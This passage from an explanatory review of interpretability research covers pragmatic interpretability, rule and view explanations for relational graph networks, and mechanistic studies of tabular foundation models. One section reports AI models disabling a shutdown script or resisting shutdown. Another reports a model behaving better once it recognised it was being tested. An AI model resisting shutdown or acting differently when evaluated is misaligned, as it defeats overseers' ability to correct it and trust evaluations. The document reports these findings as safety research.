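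Smith and colleagues couldn't tell why the autoencoder did worse than the probe. It may have missed the right concepts, or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The probe detects harmful intent without explaining how the network represents or uses it. The experiment therefore supports the claim that some practical tasks don't need a full explanation, but it is much weaker evidence that a full explanation is impossible.

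### Explanations tied to a task

Neel Nanda, whose group at Google DeepMind includes several of these researchers, is also the Nanda who helped to decode the addition network. By the end of 2025 his team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* sets out the reasons, which come down to four premises:

1. The purpose of the research is to make sure that very capable AI turns out well, preferably with results within about ten years. Understanding is a means to this.
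2. Incomplete explanations have already helped, for example by showing why a model behaved deceptively.
3. Near-complete reverse-engineering still looks far away. The errors in methods such as sparse autoencoders show no sign of disappearing, and networks can repair themselves, meaning that other parts compensate when a researcher removes one.
4. Researchers easily fool themselves unless they test their ideas on an objective task.

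The team concludes from these premises that one more researcher would usually achieve more by working on partial explanations. It doesn't want everyone to stop pursuing complete ones, which it admits might work with enough time and investment. Its position is much milder than that of Hendrycks and Hiscott, who would cut the funding and plan on the assumption that the approach will fail.

The team's alternative starts from a goal that nobody can test yet, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they are being evaluated. Researchers then choose a "proxy task", something measurable in today's models that should track the goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or training a probe, and turn to complicated ones only if those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) still recommends sparse autoencoders for suggesting explanations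 nobody had thought of, but says simpler tools work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also prefer to work with patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can strengthen or suppress to change a model's behaviour. So the two groups recommend similar work, though they disagree about how hopeless the alternative is.

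### Why Gemini disabled a shutdown script

One of the team's investigations shows what a partial explanation looks like. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems on a computer. A message warned that the machine would shut down when the model asked for the next problem, before it had finished them all. The model sometimes disabled the script that would shut the machine down, even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. This might have been a sign of self-preservation, so the team wanted to find the cause:

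1. They read the chain of thought, the working that the model writes out before it acts. It suggested that the model was weighing two instructions that it couldn't both follow, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown.
2. They predicted that the behaviour would stop if the prompt made clear which instruction came first.
3. They added a sentence giving shutdown absolute priority, and the model then complied every time.

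The explanation identifies a cause, makes a prediction that could have failed and provides a remedy. It required no access to the weights. But it doesn't cover how the network compares two instructions, or why it followed the maths instruction in some runs and the shutdown instruction in others. It may not apply to other models either. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. The equivalent for the four-line loan tree would be discovering the oddity about pay rises without learning the rest of the tree.

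### Showing that something is absent

A strong objection to partial explanations is that an auditor may want to know that a model never deceives its users, and finding no deception in a few investigations doesn't establish that. By contrast, a reader can check all four lines of the loan tree and be certain that nobody who earns under $30,000 and owes $5,000 or more gets a loan.

The difficulty is practical. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour (acting against its developers' intentions), the rate unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers calculated the difference between the model's activity on one pair of prompts, roughly "you are in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". Subtracting this difference from the model's activity made it less likely to treat the situation as a test, and the rate of misaligned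 behaviour rose to about 8%.

Google DeepMind uses this case, in which a crude method exposed a false result, to argue that partial understanding is enough for important work. The 8% is not a reliable measure either, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. The subtraction could also have pushed the model towards bad behaviour, although the team doubts it did. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a similar test on Claude Mythos, a later model. Suppressing its awareness of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, but nobody could tell whether this had removed 1% of the awareness or all of it.

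*What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* therefore asks what partial methods could offer in place of a guarantee that, for example, an AI system honestly reports its beliefs. Gao worries that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning, like software that someone repaired by switching settings until it ran.

Nanda accepts that partial methods can't prove that something is absent from a model, but doubts that more ambitious methods will. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he asks whether someone would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure they hadn't missed anything. One reader suggested running only the 99.9% that people understand and leaving out the rest. Another replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models that they cover. Nanda added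 that the pieces people think they understand could still carry hidden information, and that many individually sensible rules might combine in unexpected ways.

A comment on Gao's essay raises the same objection to a long manual. To be certain of even one answer, a reader would have to know that nothing elsewhere in the network overrides it, so she would need all the detail the manual was supposed to let her skip. The need to prove that something is absent from a network is therefore a good reason to want a complete explanation, but it doesn't make one easier to get. Nanda expects that no current line of research will provide highly reliable checks on superintelligent systems, and would combine several imperfect checks.

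### What full access to the weights changes

The comparison with weather and brains has an obvious weakness. Meteorologists can't record every molecule in a storm and rerun the storm with one molecule moved, but researchers can read every weight in a network, change any of them and repeat the run exactly. Nanda and colleagues relied on this when they replaced most of the addition network's neurons with formulas.

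Another reader of Nanda's post, who has worked in neuroscience, agrees that this access is an important difference but doubts that it removes the basic obstacles. The results so far support the doubt. Full access solves the problem of measurement, but the resulting description can still be too long to read. Turner and colleagues had full access to their tiny language model and still had millions of useful weights to interpret. Self-repair also makes experiments harder to interpret, because removing an important part may change very little.

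Whether Hendrycks and Hiscott are right therefore depends on what is inside networks. If their parts have separate meanings and a faithful description can be reasonably short, the comparison with weather fails. In his remark about pedestrians, Hinton also assumes that readable models must be less accurate on such tasks. And if complexity is the obstacle, tabular data alone shouldn't make a model explainable, so a large pretrained network for tables should be nearly as hard to describe as one for text.

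The pragmatic case depends less on these answers. Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, a targeted investigation might still be the quickest way to find out why a model disabled a script. The case would be much weaker if complete and faithful descriptions were easy to produce, because auditors could check directly whether something is absent from a model.

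## Is it the data or the model? Deep networks over linked tables and graphs

Deep networks that learn directly from linked tables are a good test of whether meaningful columns are enough to make a model explainable, because they combine named data with an opaque model. Every input has a name, such as "status" or "total_amount", and every link has a definite meaning, such as which customer placed an order. If meaningful columns were enough, these networks would be easy to explain as a whole.

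### How a network reads a database

Most of these networks start by turning the database into a graph. Rissaki, Fountalis and colleagues (2026), in *Database Views as Explanations for Relational Deep Learning*, describe the usual conversion:

1. Each row becomes a node, and the name of its table becomes the node's type.
2. Each key reference becomes an edge. In the shop database, order O1 contains the customer_id C1, so an edge connects the two rows.
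3. A small trained network called an encoder turns the row's other columns into a list of numbers. The encoder ignores the keys, which only define edges.

A graph neural network then updates each node's list from the lists of its neighbours. One layer of a typical version computes

h′(v) = σ(b + A h(v) + Σₖ Bₖ agg{h(u) : u is connected to v by a link of type k})

Here h(v) is the current list for node v, and h′(v) is the new one. The matrices A and Bₖ contain the weights, b is a list of constants, and σ is a simple function such as ReLU. The function agg combines any number of neighbours into one list by taking the largest value, the sum or the mean. Each type of link has its own matrix, so the model can weight a customer's orders and reviews differently. After one layer, a customer's list reflects her orders, and after two it also reflects whatever those orders link to, such as products.

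The rule-learning example has four customers. C1, a private customer with one delivered and one returned order, has left the shop. The other three have stayed: C2 (business, one delivered order), C3 (private, one delivered order) and C4 (business, one returned order). The table shows four one-layer networks with made-up weights. "Private" is 1 for private customers and 0 for businesses, and each network predicts that a customer will leave if the score reaches the threshold.

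| Score | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private + 1 if any order was returned (largest value) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Private + number of returned orders (sum) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Private + share of orders returned (mean) | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Private + number returned − 0.5 × number delivered (sum with a negative weight) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

All four networks are right about all four customers, but they would make different predictions for new customers. The largest-value network predicts that private customers with at least one returned order will leave, the same rule that the logic program found. The sum network also predicts that anyone with two returned orders will leave. The mean network predicts that private customers will leave if at least half of their orders were returned. In the last network, two deliveries cancel out one return.

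Deep relational machines, which Huma Lodhi proposed in 2013, are an earlier approach to deep learning on linked data. They use inductive logic programming to find conditions such as "this customer has a returned order" and feed the yes-or-no answers into an ordinary deep network. People can read each condition but still can't follow how the network combines them.

### Rules that hold on every dataset

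The logical rules in this research are mostly written in Datalog, a language of if-then rules whose conditions are joined by "and". Its basic form has no "not". A rule is sound for a network if the network also predicts every conclusion of the rule, on any dataset whatsoever:

conclusions of the rule on D ⊆ predictions of the network on D, for every dataset D

A set of rules is complete if it reproduces every prediction the network makes. If it is both sound and complete, it is equivalent to the network and gives a perfect global explanation. Soundness is much stricter than high fidelity, which researchers measure on a sample of records. A single counterexample makes a rule unsound, even if it comes from a dataset that nobody will ever collect.

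Adding facts to a database never removes a conclusion that follows from basic Datalog rules. It also never removes a prediction made by a network that has no negative weights and combines neighbours by largest value or sum, since a new order can raise a customer's score but never lower it. This makes soundness easy to check. To test the rule "private customers with a returned order leave", a researcher runs the network on a database with just one private customer and one returned order. The largest-value network gives a score of 2, so the rule is sound. Any other database that meets the rule's conditions contains the same two facts plus others, which can't lower the score. A rule with several variables takes a few more runs, because two variables may stand for the same thing.

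For these restricted networks, researchers can also find a complete set of rules. In a largest-value network, each number in a node's new list depends on at most one neighbour for each type of link and each position in the neighbours' lists. Researchers can therefore trace a prediction back through a tree of nodes with a limited number of branches and a depth equal to the number of layers. Only finitely many such trees exist, so a program can in principle turn each one into a rule, test it and keep the sound rules. Together, these rules reproduce every prediction.

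Sums are harder because any number of neighbours can contribute. But if all weights are non-negative, then beyond some number, extra neighbours don't change the answer. In the shop's sum network, a third return changes nothing, so two rules are enough. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) credit earlier work by Tena Cucala's group with these results for both kinds of network, then ask what happens when weights can be negative.

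### High accuracy without a single sound rule

Morris and colleagues studied the relational graph convolutional network, a popular model for knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, and the model predicts missing facts. They used a version that adds up the neighbours' values and allows negative weights.

For some tests, the researchers started with WordNet, which records relations between words, or Freebase, a collection of general facts. They applied known rules, such as "if x and y have relation R, they also have relation S", and added the conclusions to the graph. A network that learned these rules would do very well at predicting the facts the researchers had held back.

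The standard networks reached accuracies of up to 99.66%, yet no Datalog rule was sound for any of them. For every type of fact that the networks could predict, Morris and colleagues found a pattern of extra facts that lowers the score further with each repetition. With enough repetitions, the score falls below the threshold, whatever conditions a rule sets. The same can happen in the last shop network, where a thousand delivered orders would lower the score of a private customer with a returned order to −498.

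They then retrained the networks, setting every negative weight to zero after each training step. The last column of this table covers only planted rules without "not", since the others can't be sound for such a network:

| Data | Accuracy of standard network | Accuracy without negative weights | Planted rules that became sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet with very many conclusions of simple rules | 99.66% | 99.67% | 98% |
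| WordNet with symmetry rules | 98.95% | 100% | 100% |
| Freebase with simple rules | 92.2% | 97.5% | 54% |
| WordNet with simple rules and rules containing "not" | 89.0% | 66.9% | 52% |
| WordNet with longer rules and rules containing "not" | 83.3% | 62.7% | 50% |
| NELL, a collection of general facts with no planted rules | 60.4% | 91.9% | – |

Requiring sound rules barely lowered accuracy when the planted rules had no "not", but lowered it by more than 20 percentage points when some did. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a network without negative weights can't withdraw a prediction when a new fact is added. On the mixed WordNet data in the fourth row, a compromise cleared only the smallest weights, until just over half of the outputs behaved like Datalog rules. It reached 69.6% accuracy and made 30% of the planted rules sound.

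The large gain on NELL may partly reflect a badly chosen threshold for the standard network, which scored 60.4%. Morris and colleagues point out that they had few useful examples for choosing the threshold on their benchmarks without planted rules.

The missing rules are also a smaller problem than they seem. To be sound, a rule has to hold even for customers with a thousand orders, whether or not the shop has any such customers. The last shop network has no sound Datalog rules, but its one-line formula describes it completely. Morris and colleagues therefore ruled out one type of explanation for these networks, and others may still work. But their experiment does show that a network can be almost perfectly accurate on data generated by simple, named rules without having learned those rules in a form that holds generally.

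### Scoring pairs of nodes

The networks in the 2024 experiments could only predict a link between two things that already appeared together in some fact. Many practical systems avoid this limit with a scoring function, which takes the final lists of any two nodes and computes how likely a link is. One example, called RESCAL, uses

score = h(x)ᵀ M h(y)

where M is a grid of weights for the type of link in question. Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025), in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, showed that the earlier results carry over if M has no negative entries either. Largest-value networks with such a scoring function have an equivalent set of Datalog rules. So do sum networks, under a few further conditions. Scoring functions that measure the distance between two lists don't qualify, because they subtract one list from the other, so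 a higher number can lower the score.

The proof also reveals a weakness of these networks. In each rule of the equivalent set, the conditions on x and the conditions on y have no variable in common. Suppose a network appears to have learned that a parent's brother is an uncle:

uncle(x, y) ← brother(x, z), parent(z, y)

In a largest-value network, this rule can be sound only if a cruder rule, such as "anyone's brother is the uncle of anyone who has a parent", is sound too. The full set of rules would expose this mistake, though accuracy on a test set might not.

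The effect on accuracy again depended on the data. With RESCAL and largest-value networks, removing negative weights reduced accuracy from 92.7% to 88.6% on WordNet with simple planted rules, but raised it from 58.8% to 91.0% on a Freebase benchmark. However, on the Freebase validation data, the standard network was much better at ranking true facts above false ones, with an average precision of about 0.96, against 0.61 for the network without negative weights. On the test data, the standard network accepted 96.5% of the true facts, but nearly half of the facts it accepted were false. Morris and colleagues suspect that the standard models had overfitted. A threshold that suited the validation data but not the test data could also explain part of the gap.

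A large number of sound rules also doesn't mean that a network has learned much. With a different scoring function, 970 of the 980 possible one-condition rules on NELL were sound, but that network accepted nearly every fact, true or false, and its accuracy was only 53%.

### What averaging does to rules

In many graph networks, each node takes the mean of its neighbours' values. Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, proved that some of these networks have no equivalent set of rules even in first-order logic, which is far more expressive than Datalog and includes "not", "all" and "some". Their example is a network that checks whether at least half of a node's neighbours have some property, much like the shop's mean network. First-order logic can't compare two counts of unlimited size, but a person could still understand such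 a network because the comparison can be stated in English.

Averaging also weakens sound rules. Suppose the rule "private customers with a returned order leave" were sound for a mean network. The network would still have to predict that such a customer leaves after we added enough delivered orders to bring the share of returned ones close to zero. The return would then hardly affect the score, so the simpler rule "private customers with any order leave" would also be sound. Morris and Horrocks proved a general version of this result for a broad class of rules that, like Datalog's, never lose a conclusion when facts are added. If such a rule is sound for a mean network without negative weights, it follows from simpler sound rules that mention only the node's own properties and which types of link it has.

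They could still explain single predictions, because their method produces a sound rule for each one. The rule describes the node's surroundings, including upper limits on the number of neighbours. On a dataset about invented universities, these rules had 25 conditions on average. One of the simpler sound rules also gave the answer for all but 22 of the 1,990 correct predictions.

But some of the simple rules were absurd. One network had learned that everything is a publication. Publications in this dataset have no incoming links, so the network predicted "publication" for nodes it had no information about, and without negative weights, adding facts could not reverse the prediction. Another had learned that anyone who advises somebody is an assistant professor. The networks without negative weights had an accuracy of 91.5% on this dataset, and the sound rules made their mistakes easy to see.

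### Explaining a model with database views

Rule-based explanations need a suitable network, but Rissaki and colleagues look for a type of explanation that could apply to any model of a relational database. They explain a model by a view, which is a stored query that picks out part of the data. The idea comes from a classical definition, under which a set of views determines a query if the query gives the same answer on any two databases that agree on the views. If a view determined a model's predictions, the model could not depend on anything outside that view.

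Exact determinacy is too much to expect from a trained network, so Rissaki and colleagues measure how far a view falls short of it. They keep the view's contents fixed, scramble the rest of the database and see how much the predictions change. For an explanation E and a row s, the deviation is

dev(E, s) = average of dist(M_D(s), M_D′(s)) over scrambled databases D′ that agree with D on E

where M_D(s) is the model's prediction for s when the database is D, and dist measures the difference between two predictions. They average this over the rows and search for the explanation that minimises

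dev(E) + λ × cost(E)

The cost is the number of columns, joins or conditions in the view, and λ sets how much brevity matters.

The shop's largest-value network shows how this works. Suppose that λ is 0.05, that keys always stay in place, and that scrambling means shuffling a column's values within its table:

| Columns kept | Deviation | Cost × λ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3125 | 0 | 0.3125 |
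| Segment (private or business) | 0.175 | 0.05 | 0.225 |
| Order status | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Segment and order status | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The second row comes from shuffling the five order statuses, two of which are "returned". In three out of ten shuffles, neither of C1's orders is returned, so her prediction changes. In four out of ten, C3's only order is returned, so his prediction changes. The two business customers' predictions never change, which gives (0.3 + 0.4 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.175. The best explanation keeps both columns.

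A view identifies the data that matter to a model but not how the model combines them. All four shop networks have the same best view because they all use the segment and the order status. But for a private customer with one return and two deliveries, the first two networks predict that the customer will leave, and the other two predict that the customer will stay.

### Learning which columns to keep

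Checking every possible set of columns is out of the question for a large database, since 110 columns have 2¹¹⁰ subsets. Rissaki and colleagues therefore give each column a mask, a number *m* between 0 and 1, and replace the encoded value *x* in each row with

m × x + (1 − m) × u

where *u* is the encoded value from a random row of the same table. At *m* = 1 the column is intact, and at *m* = 0 it is pure noise. Ordinary gradient training then adjusts all the masks at once, so that predictions stay close to the original ones while the sum of the masks stays small. At the end, columns with a mask of at least 0.1 go into the explanation. The same method can put a mask on each type of link, or on groups of rows that meet a condition.

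Separate masks for columns and links can reveal things that a ranking of columns would miss. In one test, the correct answer depended only on whether a row had at least three linked rows in another table. The masks selected the link between the two tables but no columns, because the model was counting the linked rows without using their contents.

The main case study uses a clinical-trials database with 15 tables, 5.9 million rows and 140 columns, 30 of which are keys. The model predicts whether a trial will achieve its primary outcome. Its explanation keeps 10 joins and 15 of the 110 non-key columns. Important columns include the name, city and country of the trial's facilities, and three columns about its design, such as how it allocates patients to groups. The explanation includes none of the columns that describe the planned outcomes.

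Rissaki and colleagues also planted faults in this database. They added a table of reviewers' ratings that revealed the result of each trial, and the rating column received a mask of nearly 1 while all the others fell to about 0. When only three of ten review categories revealed the result, masks on groups of rows identified those three. These tests show well how a view could help someone debug a model, although a planted column that reveals the answer is unusually easy to find.

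As a further check, they trained new models on only the data that the explanations kept. On the clinical-trials task, this removed about 79% of the data, but the chance that a random successful trial scores higher than a random unsuccessful one fell only from 71.3% to 69.4%. Performance fell by similarly little on most of the 16 tasks and improved on a few. The clearest exception was predicting whether a Formula 1 driver will finish in the top three of qualifying, where the same measure fell from 76.5% to 67.3%. On another task, predicting the success rates of trial sites, the average error rose by about 15%.

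Retraining shows that the selected data contain enough information to predict the answer, but not that the original model relied on them. In one task, predicting a shop's item sales, the retrained model was slightly better than the original. But the original model's deviation stayed above 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, for every number of columns plotted. Very small sales figures can inflate this measure, but the selected data were still far from determining the original model's predictions.

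### Four ways to score a column

Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, asked whether different methods agree on which columns matter. They compared four of them on eight tasks from four databases, using both a graph neural network and a graph transformer:

- Single-column ablation replaces one column with its average or most common value and measures how much the predictions change.
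- Two other methods approximate the Shapley value, which is a column's average effect when columns are restored one by one in every possible order. An exact calculation is intractable even for a linear model, so one method samples orders at random and the other, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear formula to sampled sets of columns.
- The fourth method is the mask learning of Rissaki and colleagues.

A small example shows why these methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose a shop records each return twice, as a status in the orders table and as a refund in the payments table. A model predicts 1 (the customer leaves) if either column shows a return, and 0 otherwise. For a customer with a return in both columns, the ideal scores would be:

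| Method | Status | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| Single-column ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value (size of the effect) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mask learning | 1 | 0, or the other way round |

Removing either column alone changes nothing, so ablation gives both a score of zero. The Shapley value splits the credit between them. Mask learning searches for a small set of columns that is enough on its own, so it keeps one and drops the other.

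On the real databases, the methods agreed much more when the model predicted a number than when it predicted a category. When the graph transformer predicted a Formula 1 driver's average finishing position, all four methods gave the top score to the driver's position in earlier races. Ablation and the two Shapley methods often ranked columns similarly, while mask learning often differed and gave its maximum score to many more columns. Part of this difference may come from how the methods remove a column, since mask learning replaces its values with values from other rows and the others use an average.

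Ablation was typically about nine times as fast as Kernel SHAP, which was about 37 times as fast as sampling orders. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues therefore suggest that analysts can often use ablation instead. That advice could be badly wrong when columns duplicate each other, as in the refunds example.

The two Shapley methods also disagreed on some tasks, including predicting trial outcomes in the clinical-trials case study. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues checked that the estimates had settled and attribute the disagreement to differences between the methods. But both should approach the same exact value as the number of samples grows, so at least one must still have been inaccurate. The list of 15 columns for clinical trials is best read as one sufficient set, found by the method that most often disagrees with the others. Another method might well produce a different list for the same model.

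Fidelity doesn't always show which list is better. Kernel SHAP and mask learning ranked the columns noticeably differently for the graph transformer predicting serious side effects in trials. Yet the predictions changed by similar amounts for both lists, whether the top fifth of the columns was kept or removed.

### Inputs that no valid database could contain

All these scores come from changing the data, and the changes can create impossible rows, such as the 35-year-old with the life stage "older" in the loan example from Lee and colleagues. Their method, *RelShap*, avoids such rows by collecting constraints from the database's design, the query that flattened the tables and the data themselves, then evaluating the model only on rows that satisfy them. One constraint might be that age determines life stage, or that an applicant in North America can use only certain currencies.

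The tool can also trace each row back to its source. Only one applicant in the example is 35, so fixing the age at 35 also fixes the employment status and the transaction total. Many combinations of columns are equivalent in this way, so the tool saves time by evaluating each equivalent group only once.

This makes the inputs realistic, but it changes what the scores mean. Suppose a model uses only life stage, not age. If age comes first in the order, it gets all the credit because it determines life stage, and if life stage comes first, life stage gets all the credit. Averaging the two orders gives each column half, although the model never uses age. The score then describes the model together with the dependencies in the data, which may be what an applicant wants to know but is misleading for someone debugging the model. Lee and colleagues, whose scores explain single predictions, recognise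 this tension between being true to the model and being true to the data.

The same problem affects views. Rissaki and colleagues got similar results whether they shuffled the columns outside a view separately or together, but both methods break the connection between those columns and the ones inside the view. If a view keeps age and leaves out life stage, the test will still include 35-year-olds labelled "older". A change in the predictions may then only reflect the model's predictions for people who could not exist.

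### What the data contribute and what the model contributes

The best evidence that the model matters comes from WordNet with planted symmetry rules. In both the 2024 experiments and those of Morris and Horrocks, a two-layer network without negative weights reached 100% accuracy on it. When the network summed the values of neighbouring nodes, all the planted rules were sound. When it took their mean, hardly any rules were sound (0.4 per network on average). The data, their names and the accuracy were the same, so the way the network combines neighbours' values must account for most of the difference.

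Meaningful columns and links let people judge an explanation once they have one. Anyone who knows how a university works can see that "everyone who advises somebody is an assistant professor" is wrong. The pixel rules that Bologna and colleagues extracted from image classifiers were also faithful, but nobody can say whether a rule about pixel 40,112 is sensible. Restricting the model makes it possible to get an explanation that is guaranteed to be correct. Without such restrictions, named data still allow useful partial explanations, such as a list of the columns and joins that matter.

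This comparison with images is weak evidence, however, because the data, the networks and the explanation methods all differ. A better experiment would change the data and the model separately:

1. Choose a database task where removing negative weights costs no accuracy.
2. Create a second version of the data in which every new column is a mixture of several old ones. The mixing should be reversible, so that no information is lost but no column has a clear meaning.
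3. Train a restricted and an unrestricted network on each version, and compare only networks that are about equally accurate.
4. Explain all four networks with the same method and the same limit on length. Measure fidelity for each type of prediction, and test how well people can use the explanations to predict what the networks will do.

If meaningful columns matter most, the unrestricted network on the original data should be easier to explain than the restricted network on the mixed data, and the order should be reversed if restrictions matter most. However, a network may need negative weights to undo the mixing, in which case the restricted network would fail on the mixed data. A milder version of the test could replace the column names with codes instead of mixing the data. The networks would receive the same numbers as before, so any difference would come from the people reading the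 explanations.

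## Do large pretrained models for tables keep the advantage?

Every model for tables described so far learned from one dataset, and an explanation of it describes what it learned. A tabular foundation model is instead a transformer that its developers train once, mostly on artificial tables, and release with fixed weights. A lender can then give it a table of past applicants and one new applicant, and the model predicts the decision without any training on the lender's data. The columns still have names, but nobody designed the network to be readable. Such a model is therefore a test of Hendrycks and Hiscott's view that complexity is the real obstacle.

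### Predicting without training

The best-known family of these models is TabPFN. Its training works roughly like this:

1. A program invents a random process for generating data, such as a small network of causes and effects, and uses it to fill a table.
2. It hides the answers in some of the rows.
3. The transformer reads the table and predicts the hidden answers, and the program adjusts the weights to reduce the errors.
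4. The program starts again with a new process. *TabClustPFN* (2026) puts the total at about 130 million tables.

After this the weights never change. For a labelled table D and a new row x, the network's output should approximate

p(y | x, D) = ∫ π(y | x) p(π | D) dπ

where y is a possible answer and π is one process that could have produced the data. The formula averages the predictions of all such processes and gives more weight to those that fit the table. Suppose there were only two. The first has a probability of 0.7 and gives an 80% chance of refusal, and the second has a probability of 0.3 and gives 30%. The average is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%.

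This is the training target. Nobody can list the processes or compute the average for a real table, so the formula doesn't show how the network gets its answer.

### What counts as "the model"

A global explanation describes a model's behaviour over all inputs, and for a pretrained model such as TabPFN, the input includes the whole labelled table. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that TabPFN takes in the dataset and makes the prediction in one operation, whereas an ordinary model is fitted first and used afterwards. One might therefore want to explain either how TabPFN behaves across all labelled tables or how it makes predictions from one particular table.

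One possible target for explanation is TabPFN's weights alone. They amount to a learning procedure, so an explanation would have to cover every table anyone might supply. The five steps of the explainable boosting machine explain its learning procedure in this way, but TabPFN's procedure came from training and has no written steps.

The weights together with one fixed table form an ordinary predictor, which an auditor can query and copy with a decision tree. But if the lender adds a row or corrects a label, the predictor changes and the old copy may be wrong.

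In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) gave TabPFNv2 many tables that followed the formula z = αx + βy, each with its own α and β, and tried to read α and β from the network's activity with a probe. The probe failed when they supplied the tables separately but worked when they merged them into one table with an extra column showing which α and β applied, though they suspect it was partly detecting which group a row came from. The network doesn't seem to store "the coefficient of x" in the same way for every table, so a dictionary of its internal parts made for one table might not work for another.

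### A vote among past applicants

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to describe these models. It examines three of them on 49 classification datasets, none with more than 2,000 rows. TabPFNv2 keeps a separate list of numbers for every cell and alternates between attention across rows and across columns. TabICLv2 first compresses each row into a single list. Mitra resembles TabPFNv2 but keeps each row's label in its own slot.

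TabPFNv2 behaves much as if it held a vote. At layer 9 (the tenth of twelve, because the count starts at zero), attention gives each labelled row a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The score for answer *c* is

vote(c) = (1/H) × Σₕ Σᵢ αₕᵢ × 1[yᵢ = c]

Here H is the number of attention heads (six), αₕᵢ is the weight that head *h* gives to row *i*, and 1[yᵢ = c] is 1 if that row's label is *c* and 0 otherwise.

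Take five past applicants whose labels follow the four-line loan tree, and the familiar new applicant who earns $42,000, owes $9,000 and has worked for one year. The weights are invented and already averaged over the heads:

| Past applicant | Income | Debt | Years employed | Decision | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $45,000 | $8,000 | 1 | Refuse | 0.50 |
| B | $38,000 | $2,000 | 1 | Refuse | 0.25 |
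| C | $41,000 | $9,000 | 3 | Approve | 0.15 |
| D | $28,000 | $1,000 | 1 | Approve | 0.06 |
| E | $25,000 | $9,000 | 6 | Refuse | 0.04 |

Refusal gets 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.79 and approval gets 0.21, so the prediction is refusal. If A's label had been "approve" with the same weights, approval would have won with 0.71.

With equal weights of 0.2, refusal would get 0.6 for her and everyone else, since three of the five rows are refusals. When Biloš and colleagues made the weights equal in the real network, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, about what one gets by always giving the most common answer. The weights at layer 9 are therefore necessary, although later layers may still adjust the result.

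TabICLv2 turns each row into a list of 512 numbers. Its predictions are close to those of a different rule, which averages the lists for each class and chooses the class whose average is nearest to the new row's list. If the lists had only two numbers, the refused applicants might average (2, 1) and the approved ones (7, 4). A new applicant at (3, 2) is 1.4 away from the refused average and 4.5 from the approved average, so the rule predicts refusal.

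### How well the rules fit

Biloš and colleagues call a rule a faithful surrogate if it meets four conditions:

1. Its probabilities have an average correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
2. Its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the model's.
3. Its answers agree with the model's, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8. Kappa is fidelity corrected for chance agreement. The copy that approved all 1,000 loan applicants, with a fidelity of 94%, would have a kappa of zero.
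4. It survives an intervention that preserves only the parts of the network the rule mentions.

The vote met all four criteria for TabPFNv2 on 40 of the 49 datasets, and the nearest class average met them for TabICLv2 on 43. Meeting all four is a much stricter test than most surrogates in the second view had to pass.

They also tried each rule on the other models' internal activity. The table gives average accuracy against the true answers:

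| Model | The model itself | Weighted vote | Nearest class average | Five nearest rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 85.4% | 80.4% | 52.3% | 54.7% |
| TabICLv2 | 86.4% | 47.0% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| Mitra | 86.0% | 81.5% | 76.9% | 78.9% |

The three models are about equally accurate, but the rule that suits TabPFNv2 is useless for TabICLv2, and vice versa. A description of one tabular foundation model therefore can't simply be assumed to apply to another.

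The table also shows some weaknesses. Biloš and colleagues say that Mitra's vote misses their standard because it is 4.5 points less accurate than the model. TabPFNv2's average gap is larger, at 5.0 points. If the two sets of runs are comparable and 40 datasets have gaps of at most 3 points, the other nine must average at least about 14. For TabICLv2, a vote among the five nearest rows does as well as the class averages, so the results don't single out one rule.

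The vote matches TabPFNv2 less closely as the number of classes grows. Its average correlation with the model's probabilities falls from 0.93 for two classes to 0.80 for ten. When the model predicts a number instead of a class, the vote becomes a weighted average of the labelled rows' values. Biloš and colleagues report that this average still describes TabPFNv2, but they found no simple rule for TabICLv2's numeric predictions.

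They then used the rules to predict how the models would fail. Flipping the labels of the most central rows should corrupt a vote, and replacing each value with its rank in the column should distort the distances to class averages. On 24 datasets, TabPFNv2 lost 3.7 points and TabICLv2 lost 3.3 when labels were flipped, and they lost 8.0 and 10.1 when values were replaced with ranks. Both attacks hurt these models more than an ordinary neural network trained on the same altered data, which suggests that the models depend on similarity between rows. But each attack did about the same damage to both models, so the results do little to distinguish the vote from the class averages.

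### Where do the weights come from?

In the example of the five applicants, C's income and debt almost match the new applicant's, but C has a lower weight than B, whose debt is far lower. Perhaps years employed matters more at this income. We can't confirm this from the vote, which uses the weights but doesn't explain them.

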